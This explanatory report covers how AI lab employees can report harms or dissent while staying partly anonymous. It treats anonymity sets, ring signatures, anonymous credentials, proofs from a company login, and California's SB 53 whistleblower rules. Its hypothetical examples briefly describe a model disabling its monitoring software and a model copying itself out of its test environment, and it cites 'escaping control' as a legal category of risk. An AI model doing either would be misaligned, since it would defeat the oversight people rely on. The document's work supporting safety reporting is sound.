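# Partial anonymity in reporting AI harms and raising dissent at AI labs

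## What does partial anonymity hide, and what does it reveal?

In partial anonymity, a speaker hides who they are but reveals some chosen facts about themselves, such as their employer, job or years of experience. Examples include a newspaper quotation from "a senior official" and a signature on an open letter that reads "Anonymous, currently OpenAI". Hiding the name gives the speaker some protection against punishment or embarrassment, and the visible facts help the audience judge whether the speaker is in a position to know.

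*Mitigating Barriers to Public Social Interaction with Meronymous Communication* (Soliman, Kang and colleagues, 2024) calls partial anonymity "meronymity", from the Greek for "part" and "name". It defines a meronym as a trustworthy description of a person that does not identify them, such as a doctoral student in human-computer interaction with between one and five papers at two particular conferences. The intended users were junior academics who were shy of asking basic questions in front of senior ones. They mostly risk embarrassment, whereas an employee who reports a danger at an AI company may be risking a career.

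The companies that build the most capable AI systems, usually called labs, hold much of the evidence about what those systems can do. In June 2024, thirteen current and former lab employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that the labs had only weak obligations to share such information with governments and none to share it with civil society. Staff were therefore among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from taking their concerns outside. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law did not help much because it covers illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them did not involve any. Six of the thirteen hid their names, with some reason. A few weeks earlier, as Bullock and Arnold (2025) recount, news had broken that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was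 pressing departing employees to promise never to criticise it or else lose equity they had already earned. The company apologised and said it would not enforce the terms.

The public cannot test a model that nobody has released, so outsiders still depend on insiders. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, November 2026) draws on more than two dozen unnamed sources to describe debates at OpenAI and Anthropic over unreleased models that many employees no longer believe the companies can release safely. Outsiders depend on insiders in other industries too. In at least 90% of the cases in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026), the whistleblower worked for the organisation that had done wrong. Anonymity is difficult at AI labs because the people who know a given model well may number only a few dozen, and they sit in the same meetings and know one another's opinions.

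### Five arrangements

Someone with a concern can raise it under their own name, so everyone knows who is speaking. They can also report it confidentially, in which case the recipient knows their name but promises not to pass it on. Transparency International's *Open, confidential or anonymous reporting?* gives a more exact condition, that nobody reveals the name without the reporter's consent.

Full anonymity is much stricter. Crimestoppers, a British charity that takes tips about crime, promises it to every caller, and its *What is the difference between anonymity and confidentiality?* defines it as being "unidentifiable, untraceable and unreachable". The charity deliberately keeps even the caller's gender, location and relationship to the offender out of its records. The drawback is that the caller can't be reached for more information. Transparency International Estonia's *Confidential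 vs. anonymous reporting* points out that a recipient can go back to a confidential reporter to clarify the circumstances, but usually not to an anonymous one.

A pseudonym is a lasting false name. USENIX's *Levels of ‘Nymity’*, a slide from a computer security conference, describes anonymous events as unconnected and pseudonymous events as linked to each other but not to the real person. A pseudonym can therefore earn a reputation. Soliman and colleagues note that a meronym cannot, because it describes a class of people and several of them may be posting under the same description. However, a pseudonym alone tells a newcomer nothing about the person behind it. Speakers can combine the two, but this has a drawback, which the arithmetic below shows.

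Verified anonymity is partial anonymity in which someone or something has checked the visible facts. Identity markers lend credibility only after such a check, according to MIT News' *For more open and equitable public discussions on social media, try “meronymity”*. Soliman and colleagues took their markers from an existing database of scholars' publications. Checks vary in strength. In *Privacy, Anonymity, and Perceived Risk in Open Collaboration*, McDonald, Hill and colleagues (2019) borrow the researcher Judith Donath's example that a message sent from an MIT email address is better evidence that the sender belongs to MIT than a signature line saying so. Soliman and colleagues regard even the email address as unreliable proof. The text of the Right to Warn letter gives readers no way to check "currently OpenAI", so they have to trust its organisers.

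| Arrangement | Who learns the name | What the audience sees | Who has checked it | Can the recipient reply? | Can readers link two messages? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named | Everyone | The name and all that follows from it | Anyone who cares to | Yes | Yes |
| Confidential | The recipient | Whatever the recipient passes on | The recipient | Yes | Only if the recipient says so |
| Pseudonymous | Nobody, or the service that runs the account | A lasting false name | Usually nobody | Usually, through the account | Yes |
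| Verified anonymous | Nobody, or the checker | Chosen facts | A person, an organisation or software | Depends on the channel | Depends on the design |
| Fully anonymous | Nobody | The message alone | Nobody | Usually not | Not without clues in the text |

The columns matter more than the rows because real systems mix the arrangements. A newspaper source is normally confidential to the journalist and verified anonymous to the reader, who relies on the journalist to check who the source is. Soliman and colleagues' design works similarly, in that a poster can privately show their full identity to an endorser, who then vouches for them in public. Some of their participants felt that telling even a few helpers compromised their anonymity. So a lab that advertises an "anonymous" channel has not specified which people and machines will receive the reporter's name.

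Linking is the easiest of these to overlook. McDonald and colleagues cite the sociologist Gary Marx, for whom anonymity means hiding several kinds of identifying information at once, including name, location and patterns of behaviour. The technical details that a web browser sends to every site can act as a persistent pseudonym, so two messages may be traceable to one machine even if neither carries a name.

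### Incidents, wrongdoing and disagreement

How much a speaker needs to reveal about themselves depends on what they have to say. Suppose a test at a lab finds that a new model has switched off the software meant to monitor it. An engineer who describes what happened is filing an incident report. If a manager then cuts the result from a document bound for a regulator and the engineer reports the manager, that is whistleblowing, because the report is about wrongdoing. If the company instead discloses everything, judges the risk acceptable and releases the model, a researcher who objects is dissenting from a decision they think is mistaken.

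The recipient of the incident report needs to know whether the engineer saw the event and which system was involved. Once the logs confirm the report, the engineer's rank and record hardly matter, but the recipient's ability to ask further questions is still quite important.

An accusation needs more support because a false one harms somebody, so an investigator will want to know how the reporter got the evidence and how they are connected to the accused. The reporter's legal protection can also depend on who they are. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines whistleblower protections as legal safeguards against retaliation for people, generally employees, who report misconduct, illegal activities, fraud or other wrongdoing. A reporter who later needs that protection may have to show that they worked at the lab and made the report. Transparency International notes that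 some organisations warn anonymous reporters they may get less support because no document ties them to the disclosure. It argues that whistleblowers who report anonymously and are then identified by others without their consent should have full protection. A well-designed channel would let reporters keep private proof that they wrote the report, in case they need protection later.

Dissent requires speakers to disclose the most about themselves. Logs can't settle whether a release is wise, so readers judge an objection largely by the competence of the person making it, which is hard to show without describing a career. A large number of sources can partly make up for those missing details. The most quotable line in Mills's article, a warning that models smarter than people will be able to trick them, comes from "one researcher", with no employer given. That description protects the speaker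 well but gives readers very little basis for judging the warning. Much of the article's credibility comes from its count of more than two dozen sources.

### The anonymity set

*A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization* (Pfitzmann and Hansen, 2010) defines anonymity as not being identifiable within a set of people, called the anonymity set. This set contains everyone who could be the speaker, given what the person trying to identify the speaker knows. Each true fact the speaker reveals either shrinks the set or leaves it unchanged.

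Suppose a lab has 4,000 staff. That size is plausible, since Palazzolo's organisation chart *Anthropic*, last updated in May 2026, lists around 3,000 employees at that company, up from roughly 300 in December 2023. One of the 4,000 writes a public warning about a model and includes three facts about themselves.

| What the speaker has revealed (invented example) | People left in the set | Bits revealed by this fact | Bits of anonymity left |
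|---|---|---|---|
| Works at the lab | 4,000 | – | 12.0 |
| Is a safety researcher | 200 | 4.3 | 7.6 |
| Worked on this model's evaluations | 25 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Has been at the company over two years | 5 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

A bit here is one halving of the set. A set of *n* equally likely people provides log₂ *n* bits of anonymity, and a fact that cuts the set from *a* people to *b* reveals log₂(*a*/*b*) bits. Going from 4,000 people to 200 divides the set by 20, which reveals a little over four bits. Bits are convenient because they can be added, while the factors by which each fact shrinks the set have to be multiplied. The speaker began with about 12 bits, revealed 9.6 of them in three unremarkable phrases, and has 2.3 left.

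How much a fact helps identify someone depends on what is already known. If only safety researchers worked on the evaluations, then someone who has mentioned the evaluations reveals nothing more by adding "safety researcher". Two years' tenure may be common at a large company, but it rules out 20 people when the speaker is already known to be one of 25. Soliman and colleagues found a similar risk in academia, where exposure becomes more likely as people combine signals and is most likely in small fields. They suggest software that checks a description against a database and warns the user when it is too distinctive.

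Assuming that all five people are equally likely to be the speaker is generous. Pfitzmann and Hansen suggest measuring the anonymity that a whole system provides by its entropy, the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over everyone in the set, where *p* is the probability that a given person is the speaker. Suppose one of the five had argued the same case in meetings all year, so that colleagues put the odds at 80% for that person and 5% for each of the others. The entropy would fall from 2.3 bits to 1.1. If 400 people replaced the other four and shared the remaining 20% equally, the entropy would rise to about 2.5 bits, higher than for five equal suspects, but the outspoken colleague would still be at 80%. Pfitzmann and Hansen make the general point that enlarging the set does not protect "likely suspects". This matters especially for dissent, since people who object in public have often objected in private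 first.

The set also differs between observers. Newspaper readers may see 25 candidates, while an employer with a record of who opened the relevant file sees three. Pfitzmann and Hansen assume that observers forget nothing, so the set for a given message normally only shrinks. A pseudonym can shrink it further by linking messages. In an invented lab, one message comes from a safety researcher who worked on the evaluations, which describes 25 people, and another comes from a safety researcher with over two years at the company, which describes 40. If the messages are unlinked, each has its own set of candidates. If they share a pseudonym, the sender must fit both descriptions, and only five people do.

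For most of their analysis, Pfitzmann and Hansen assume that the observer learns nothing about the sender from the content of the message. That assumption usually fails for a warning about a lab's model. If only six people know a detail in the warning, the possible senders are narrowed to those six, however it is signed, and a colleague or a language model may recognise the writer's prose.

Behaviour around a report can also identify the reporter, and the organisation can help prevent this. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers a scheme in which lab employees visit an outside inspector who is checking compliance with a treaty. It suggests making every visit the same length, so that employees with a lot to say don't stand out from colleagues with nothing to report. Sending everyone may be impractical at the largest firms in the supply chain, some of which have around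 100,000 employees.

All this conflicts with what audiences want. The scholars Soliman and colleagues interviewed were reluctant to answer fully anonymous posts. One wondered whether such a post might be a quiz or a test, and several said that a few facts about the asker would make the request seem genuine. The facts that persuade audiences are mostly the ones that narrow down who the writer could be, because a witness is worth hearing when few other people were in a position to see the same thing.

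Some details add more credibility than others for the amount they reveal about the speaker's identity, though, so a careful speaker can choose which to include. In the invented lab, "worked on this model's evaluations" reveals 3 bits and establishes first-hand knowledge, which an incident report badly needs. "Over two years at the company" reveals 2.3 bits and adds little to an account of something that happened last week. Leaving it out keeps the number of possible speakers at 25. The same phrase might be worth including in an argument that the lab's standards have slipped since 2024. Verifying a fact is better than adding another, because it gives the claim more weight without narrowing the set of possible speakers. Once readers can be sure that the speaker is one of the lab's 200 safety researchers, there are still 200 people who could have made the claim.

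## How can people prove they work at an AI lab without giving their names?

The simplest way is to show the evidence to someone the audience already trusts. A safety researcher can log in to a work account in front of a journalist, who then quotes "a safety researcher at the lab". A lawyer can similarly vouch for a client to a regulator. Since the 1980s, cryptographers have worked on an alternative in which the audience checks a mathematical proof and nobody has to learn the name. These proofs work, but they require cryptographic keys or credentials that most AI lab staff don't have.

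### Trusting a person or a company

A human checker can do more than confirm a job title. A journalist, for example, can ask for documents, test what the source knows and call a second source. But the source's name is then in the checker's memory, notes and phone, and a court order, a hacker or a careless remark may expose it.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that works on protections for AI employees, surveys staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta about what stops them from raising concerns and which channels they could use. The survey was developed with Coventry University. Every question is optional, including which company the respondent works for, so AIWI has to judge whether each respondent works at a lab without knowing who they are.

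The survey team starts with what it calls "verified entry points", where the way people are recruited gives a first indication of who is answering. The survey also includes questions that look trivial but that only an insider should be able to answer. The team watches for odd patterns in how people move through the form and afterwards removes responses that contradict themselves.

These checks probably stop pranksters better than determined impostors. Someone can forward a link, and a person who recently left the lab could easily answer the insider questions. That may be tolerable in a survey, where a few false responses barely change the percentages, but the checks would be much too weak for a single accusation against a named manager.

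The checks also seem to conflict with the survey's privacy promises, because AIWI advertises "no metadata collection" but says that it monitors metadata on survey completion. It may mean that it records timings and page order but not network addresses, which would be a reasonable compromise, but respondents would have to guess that. AIWI is clearer about devices. It advises people to use a personal device and a private network, and offers a code to scan if they opened the survey at work. AIWI plans to publish a report but does not seem to have released any results by early December 2026, so outsiders can't yet tell how many responses failed the checks. Separately, it has documented six named whistleblowers and 16 anonymous reports from AI and other large technology companies.

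Blind, an app on which technology workers discuss their employers, automatically checks where users work by sending a code to their work email address. Whoever enters the code can post as an employee of that company. *Nozee* (Guo and Chung, 2023) points out that Blind's server receives the address, which often contains the user's name. Blind says it verifies workplaces without storing emails.

In December 2018 a security researcher found that Blind had stored some users' work email addresses in plain text. According to Gizmodo's *Blind Says Security Lapse That Exposed User Data Was ‘Our Mistake’*, the company had copied data to a test system while improving a troubleshooting program and left the addresses there. Blind estimated that the lapse affected about 10% of its users, those who had logged in or signed up between 1 November and 19 December. It deleted the data and, at the time, had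 found no malicious use of it. Its head of US operations said that the main database had never held plain-text addresses. That may well be true, but a promise not to keep names has to cover every log and test copy as well as the main database.

The employer runs the mailbox that receives Blind's verification code, so it can see who got one. Some employers may also block the app. Business Insider's *Tesla employees are complaining that the company is trying to block Blind* reports that Tesla staff suspected theirs of doing so. Blind also has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with employers, because it sells them recruiting and "sentiment analysis" tools, according to The Information. Users are therefore trusting a company whose customers include the firms they complain about, though none of this shows that Blind has passed on anybody's identity.

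### Ring signatures

An ordinary digital signature identifies its signer, because the signer makes it with a secret key and anyone can check it with the matching public key. *How to Leak a Secret* (Rivest, Shamir and Tauman, 2001) proposed the ring signature, which proves that one person on a list signed a message without revealing which one. The paper's example is a cabinet member who wants to convince a journalist that a leak about the prime minister comes from the cabinet.

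Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe run a model's safety tests and Ben wants to send a warning. Each has a public key, which here is a scrambling rule that anyone can apply but only its owner can reverse. To keep the numbers small, this example uses only 0 to 22 and replaces any larger result with its remainder after division by 23. Ana's rule raises a number to the power 3, Ben's to the power 5 and Chloe's to the power 7.

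1. Ben puts his message through a public formula that turns any text into a number. He gets 4, which sets the mixing step for this message: double the number and add 4.
2. He picks a random starting number, 10.
3. He picks random numbers for his colleagues, 2 for Ana and 3 for Chloe, and applies their public rules. Ana's 2 becomes 8 and Chloe's 3 becomes 2.
4. The calculation has to go round all three people and return to 10. At each person, it adds that person's scrambled number and then applies the mixing step. Ben works forwards from 10 past Ana and reaches 17. He works backwards from 10 past Chloe and reaches 1. His own scrambled number must turn 17 into 1, and only 16 does.
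5. He reverses his own rule to find the number that scrambles to 16. His secret key is the knowledge that raising to the power 9 undoes raising to the power 5, and it gives him 8.
6. He publishes the message, the three public keys, the starting number 10, and the numbers 2, 8 and 3.

A reader who wants to check the signature goes round the ring using only public information.

| Person | Number in the signature | After the person's public rule | Added to the running number | After mixing |
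|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 8 | 10 + 8 = 18 | 17 |
| Ben | 8 | 16 | 17 + 16 = 33, leaving 10 | 1 |
| Chloe | 3 | 2 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 10 |

The calculation ends where it started, so somebody must have reversed one of the three rules, but the reader can't tell whose. If Ana had signed, she might have picked 8 for Ben and 3 for Chloe at random and worked out 2 for herself, giving an identical signature. For this message and starting number, 529 sets of three numbers bring the calculation back to its start, and each is equally likely whoever signs, so even unlimited computing power doesn't help to find the signer. Anyone could forge a signature in this example, because a rule on 23 numbers can be reversed by trial and error. Real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, and the real mixing step is a proper encryption function.

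Ana and Chloe don't have to agree to be included in the ring, or even know about it. The journalist never learns the signer's name, so a judge can't force the journalist to reveal it. Rivest and colleagues consider the method practical for rings of hundreds of people. But the signature has to list everyone in the ring, so one covering a lab of 4,000 people would take up about two megabytes with common key sizes.

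Ben can also keep the option of proving later that he wrote the message. He generates his colleagues' numbers from a secret seed instead of picking them at random, and reveals the seed when he wants the credit or needs legal protection as a whistleblower. But the seed becomes evidence against him if somebody finds it before he reveals it, and a sufficiently powerful computer could in principle search for it.

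The main obstacle is getting colleagues' keys. Ben can hide only among colleagues whose public keys a reader can match to real employees, and labs don't publish a list of those keys. *Today's Ring Signatures and Related Tools* identifies the cryptocurrency Monero as the only visible use of the technique, and that use doesn't help whistleblowers. It also describes Nostringer, a tool that uses keys from Nostr, a small social network whose users hold their own keys. Nobody had formally audited the tool's security, and the developer who wrote the piece didn't expect OpenAI or Anthropic staff to join Nostr in large numbers. The same developer posted a message signed by a ring whose only other member was Edward Snowden, who leaked US surveillance secrets in 2013. As the developer admits, readers will easily guess which of the two wrote it, even though the signature doesn't reveal this.

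### When someone can unmask the signer

Ring signatures protect malicious liars and honest reporters equally. Group signatures, which David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced in 1991, address this with a manager who decides who belongs to the group and gives each member a special key. Outsiders can see only that some member signed, but the manager can work out which one.

For someone reporting on their employer, it matters most who the manager is. Rivest and colleagues object that the prime minister may control the manager, and a lab that ran its own scheme could do the same. A regulator or professional body would be a better manager, perhaps with the unmasking key split so that two organisations must agree to use it. Researchers are still trying to combine anonymity with traceability. *Electronic Reporting Using SM2-Based Ring Signcryption* (Yu, Jie and Li, 2025) proposes a system that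 hides the reporter but can trace "malicious whistleblowers". Cryptography can't determine who is malicious, and an employer will often see an embarrassing but accurate report as malicious.

### Anonymous credentials

A ring signature proves only that the signer is on a list. An anonymous credential can carry other facts, such as a job title or a start date. Cryptography Engineering's *Anonymous credentials* compares the simplest kind, which Chaum proposed in the 1980s, to the wristband a nightclub gives out after checking a customer's age. The bartender can then serve the customer without needing their name.

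In the digital version, the user's computer picks a long random serial number. The issuer checks who the user is and signs the number without seeing it, through a procedure called a blind signature. Later the user shows the number and the signature to a website, which confirms that the signature is genuine and that nobody has used the number before. Because the issuer never saw the number, it can't connect the visit to a person, even if it shares all its records with the website.

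A lab could sign a record of each employee's team, job and start date. An employee could then use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, to prove "I am a safety researcher here and joined before 2025" without giving the exact date or showing the record. This is called selective disclosure, and it suits partial anonymity well because the speaker can choose which facts to reveal and how precisely to state them. For example, "before 2025" narrows the set of possible speakers much less than an exact date does.

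In the early 2000s, Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya designed signatures that make such proofs efficient. A later scheme, BBS, is named after its inventors, Boneh, Boyen and Shacham, and signs a list of facts together. *BBS per Verifier Linkability* (Kalos and Bernstein, 2026) explains that nobody can tell whether two BBS proofs came from the same credential. *EUDI Wallet & Anonymous Credentials* (Lehmann, 2026) gives rough estimates of 10 milliseconds and one kilobyte for a BBS proof, compared with 400 milliseconds and 300 kilobytes for a zero-knowledge proof about an ordinary signature.

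The wristband kind of credential is already widely used. Cryptography Engineering estimates that billions of people use one version, Privacy Pass, through companies such as Apple and Cloudflare, mostly without knowing it. Credentials that carry several facts have spread much more slowly. *Digital Identity Wallets* (2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), still describes anonymous credentials as not widely adopted. In June 2026, the IETF, which sets internet standards, listed BBS as a draft. However, *Zero Knowledge Proofs for the Age Verification Solution*, part of an EU specification for age checks, says Google has reportedly built a zero-knowledge scheme into its Wallet app.

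EU member states must offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. Lehmann explains that the wallet relies on ordinary digital signatures because the secure chips in phones support nothing else and regulators have yet to approve the alternatives. Issuers give each user a batch of one-time credentials, which stops two websites from recognising the same person. With these signatures, however, an issuer and a website can still identify the user by comparing records. An employer that issued such a credential could therefore identify an employee who used it to criticise the company, if the website shared its records.

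A lab is the natural issuer of staff credentials because it knows who works there and what they do. A properly built anonymous credential hides the holder's identity even from the issuer, but the lab could still interfere. It could refuse to issue credentials. If staff had to ask for one, it could keep a list of who asked. It could also sign each person's credential with a different key, so that each proof would reveal which employee made it. Giving everyone a credential on their first day and publishing a single key for the whole company would largely solve these problems, but a lab that wanted to discourage dissent would have no reason to do either.

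### Proofs from a company login

Another approach uses an employee's work Google account, so it doesn't need the employer's cooperation. When the employee signs in to a website with that account, Google sends the site a signed token containing their name, email address and company domain. Anyone who sees the token can confirm that its owner works at the company, but they can also see the owner's name.

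*StealthNote* (Lisa A., 2025) describes an app that lets people prove they have a company email address without revealing their names. The app turns the user's message into a short code, called a hash, and includes it in a Google sign-in request. Google signs a token containing the hash and the user's details. The user's browser then produces a zero-knowledge proof that Google signed the token, that the token contains this hash, and that the email address ends in the company's domain. The name, full address and token stay on the user's device. The app publishes the message with the company's domain and the proof, which readers can check. Early use was modest, and BitDegree reports that most posts were short greetings or messages of support from people at cryptocurrency firms and universities.

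Guo and Chung built a similar system, Nozee, in 2023, using the token that OpenAI issues when someone logs in to ChatGPT with a work email address. They based it on ZK Email, a project that applies the same idea to the signature a company's mail server attaches to outgoing messages. On a MacBook Air, producing each proof took about 47 seconds and nearly five gigabytes of memory, and checking it took 0.28 seconds.

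These systems still need an honest company to sign the tokens. Guo and Chung acknowledge that if the signer vouched for someone who didn't own the address, Nozee couldn't detect it. At some labs the signer is also the employer. Google signs the tokens of Google DeepMind staff, and OpenAI's login system would sign those of OpenAI staff who used Nozee. An employer that signs tokens could invent employees to discredit a genuine complaint.

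Signing in to StealthNote with Google might also identify the person who posts. In Lisa A.'s description, Google receives the hash of the message at sign-in, and StealthNote later publishes the same hash. Google could match the two if it kept a record, unless the app mixed a secret random number into the hash first. Even with that precaution, a company that manages its own Google accounts can usually see which outside apps its staff have signed in to. If only three people at a lab have ever signed in to StealthNote, the lab can narrow its search to those three. Guo and Chung make the same point about Nozee, whose users are anonymous only among colleagues who log in to the same service.

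### Stopping one person from posing as many

Twenty anonymous messages calling for a release to be delayed may all come from one person, even if each has valid proof that its author works at the lab. *Traceable Ring Signature* notes that ordinary ring signatures can't rule this out, because nobody can tell whether two of them came from the same signer. Most anonymous credentials have the same property, which is normally an advantage.

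A one-per-person tag prevents anyone from being counted twice. In Kalos and Bernstein's design, each credential contains a secret number that only its holder knows, and each use has a public label, such as "petition on the March release". The holder's software turns the label into a starting value, raises it to the power of the secret number and publishes the result as a tag, along with a proof that it did the calculation correctly. Recovering the secret number from the tag is computationally infeasible. If an employee signs the same petition twice, the two tags match and the organisers count one signature. Signing another petition under a different label produces a different tag, so nobody can connect the two signatures.

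This works only if the issuer gives each person just one credential. In Kalos and Bernstein's design, the issuer contributes part of the secret number without learning the total, so a dishonest user can't simply copy someone else's number. Computing the tag from the employee's email address would be a serious mistake, because the employer has every address and could compute all 4,000 tags in moments.

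If every petition and survey used the same label, the tag would become a permanent pseudonym. Using a new label for each one avoids this.

Tags also remove some deniability. With a basic ring signature, Chloe can't prove that she didn't write the warning, so her employer has no reason to ask her to. If the signature has a tag, she can prove it by producing her own tag for the same label and showing that the two differ. An employer could tell everyone on the team to do this and scrutinize whoever refused.

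### What the proof leaves open

All these methods prove only that somebody with a certain key, credential or account produced a message, not that the person saw what they describe or that the description is true. A recruiter at the lab could pass any of these checks and then repeat a rumour about a model's test results. Proof that the author worked on the tests would be more useful, but it still wouldn't rule out a mistake or a lie. Somebody other than the owner may also be using the key. Cryptography Engineering stresses that thieves can copy digital credentials endlessly, and anonymity makes the copies hard to notice. Limiting how many times a credential can be used reduces the damage, as does tying it to a chip in the owner's phone.

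People often speak out after they resign, when it is harder to prove where they worked. The company closes their email and login accounts at once, and existing login tokens soon expire, after nine days in Nozee's case. With a ring signature, former employees still have their old keys, so readers can't tell them from current employees without knowing the date of the staff list. A credential can contain an expiry date, and the holder can prove that it hasn't passed without revealing it. The best arrangement would probably be short-lived credentials for current staff and a permanent one for former employees that said "worked here until 2026", though the employer would have to agree to issue it.

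A service may also need to ban an abusive user without finding out who they are. Cryptography Engineering describes a method in which the service puts the abuser's tag on a list, and every later visitor proves that their secret number didn't produce any tag on it. The work grows with the length of the list, so the method suits services that ban few people.

When few people could have known a fact, the recipient's response to a report can also expose the reporter. Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, consider an auditor who receives a confidential report about a team and soon inspects it. The organisation never sees the report, but it sees the inspection and can work out who probably prompted it. Richter and Kusner propose choosing inspection targets partly at random. A parameter, δ, limits how much one report can change the probability of any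 pattern of inspections. When δ is 0.1, seeing the inspections adds at most five percentage points to the organisation's chance of correctly guessing whether a particular report exists.

The protection makes the auditor less accurate. Richter and Kusner prove that the obvious method, ignoring the reports some of the time and picking a target at random, is hardly better than always picking at random. With ten teams and δ at 0.1, it would pick the most-reported team at most 20% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Their own method adds random noise to a running count of reports about each team, and does much better once one team's count is well ahead. This method suits a regulator with a steady flow of reports more than one with a single warning about a single lab. It also hides only what the choice of target reveals. Once inspectors arrive and ask for a particular file, the organisation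 can draw conclusions about the reports from that request.

No proof of employment can remove the traces that devices and networks leave. Nostr's servers can see who posts and who reads, so *Today’s Ring Signatures and Related Tools* recommends connecting through a VPN or Tor, which hide the user's network address. Timing can reveal just as much. Cryptography Engineering warns that a service that issues a credential just as it is used could match the two events by their timestamps. This is hard at Cloudflare, which handles hundreds of thousands of transactions a second, but easy at a lab where one person signs in to StealthNote at 2:02 and a post appears at 2:04. Staff would do better to get their credentials long before they need them, and to use them on a device and network the employer doesn't control.

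| Method | Who the speaker must trust | What the audience learns | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalist or lawyer | The checker | The facts the checker passes on | A court order, a hack or a careless remark exposes the name |
| AIWI's survey checks | The survey team and its software | Combined answers from people who probably work at labs | Impostors with inside knowledge get through |
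| Blind's email check | Blind, and the employer's mail system | The author has had a work address at the company | Stored addresses leak; the employer sees who received a code |
| Ring signature | The speaker's own device and software | One person on a list signed | Staff have no public keys; one suspect is obvious; one person poses as many |
| Group signature | The manager who can unmask signers | A member of the group signed | The manager gives in to pressure or works for the employer |
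| Anonymous credential | The issuer to treat all staff alike | Only the facts the holder chooses | The employer refuses to issue it, records who asks or marks each copy; a thief copies it |
| Proof from a login or email | The company that signs the token or email, and the app's code | The author controls an account at the company | Sign-in records and timing identify the author; leavers lose access |
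| One-per-person tag, added to a ring signature or credential | The issuer to give each person only one | Whether two messages under one label share an author | The employer makes staff prove they didn't sign |

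## Which channels can AI lab staff use now, and who learns their identity?

By December 2026, an AI lab employee could report a concern about a model anonymously to the EU's AI Office or New York's attorney general, and at some labs to the company itself. These channels mostly use web forms and inboxes, without the cryptographic proofs described above, so the recipient learns whatever the reporter types and whatever the reporter's device reveals. The channels differ most in what happens if the reporter is identified. An employee can be entitled to use a channel and still have no legal claim if the employer learns their name and punishes them.

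Most of the channels accept reports of broken laws, broken company commitments or very large dangers. A researcher who thinks a lawful and fully disclosed release is unwise has few official places to take the objection beyond a manager or an internal forum.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to give certain employees an internal process for reporting anonymously. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, these employees can use it if they believe in good faith that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk.

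The law treats a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must also cause the harm by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. A cyberattack that a person directs the model to carry out doesn't count, however large it is. The Institute for Law & AI worries that staff can't easily tell whether a new kind of risk passes the threshold, and points out that a risk of 49 deaths seems to fall short.

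The company must update the reporter every month on its investigation and response. In practice, doing this for an anonymous reporter requires a two-way anonymous inbox, which also lets the company ask questions. The company must give officers and directors a summary of reports and responses every quarter, but Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* notes an exception for any of them whom the report accuses. Employers must also give all staff written notice of their rights every year and have them acknowledge it, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). This helps with anonymity because staff don't have to attract attention by asking about the rules.

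It is less clear who may use SB 53's internal reporting process, which is open to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This group could include everyone who works on information security or be limited to part of the safety team. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The law does not cover contractors, although labs often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a violation of the law, including SB 53, to a government agency or a superior. The Institute for Law & AI therefore thinks all employees can probably use the internal process to report violations, but companies might not open it to them.

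Restricting access to a channel would make the people who report through it easier to identify, because using it would show that they belonged to the smaller group with access. The Institute for Law & AI expects that companies will often be able to work out who wrote an internal report, and notes that SB 53 does not explicitly forbid them from trying.

The standard for using the channel is also lower than the standard for legal protection. Good faith, meaning an honest belief, is enough to file a report, but to sue for retaliation under SB 53, the employee must have had "reasonable cause to believe" that the report concerned a violation or a substantial danger. Suppose an engineer sees a log suggesting that a new model has copied itself out of its test environment, honestly fears a catastrophe and files an anonymous report. The log turns out to be faulty, and a manager recognises the engineer's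 writing style and takes them off the project. If a court decides that a single log did not give the engineer reasonable cause, they have no retaliation claim under SB 53, even though they used the channel properly.

This gap is probably small for someone with documents or repeated test results, since the Institute for Law & AI considers "reasonable cause" a fairly generous standard. It matters more for early suspicions, which are often the reports an internal channel could handle best, because a colleague with access to the system might confirm or dismiss them in an afternoon.

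For employees who qualify, SB 53 shifts the burden of proof to the employer, allows a judge to order the retaliation to stop, and lets those who win recover their legal fees. The burden of proof matters because employers usually have another explanation for what they did. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee. She denies this, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

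Someone who reported anonymously may also need to show that the company knew who wrote the report, and private proof of authorship can't show that. The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53, so the employee's lawsuit is a greater threat to a large lab than the state's penalty.

Employees can report directly to California's attorney general or a federal authority. The attorney general runs a whistleblower hotline and passes calls on to the appropriate agency. SB 53 does not require these recipients to accept anonymous reports or keep names confidential. The attorney general also has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law. The act does not explicitly protect anyone who goes public, even when the danger is imminent.

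### Which labs does SB 53 cover?

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", which have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Only "large" frontier developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, must provide the anonymous reporting process. As of 26 January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI counted two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and classed only OpenAI as large.

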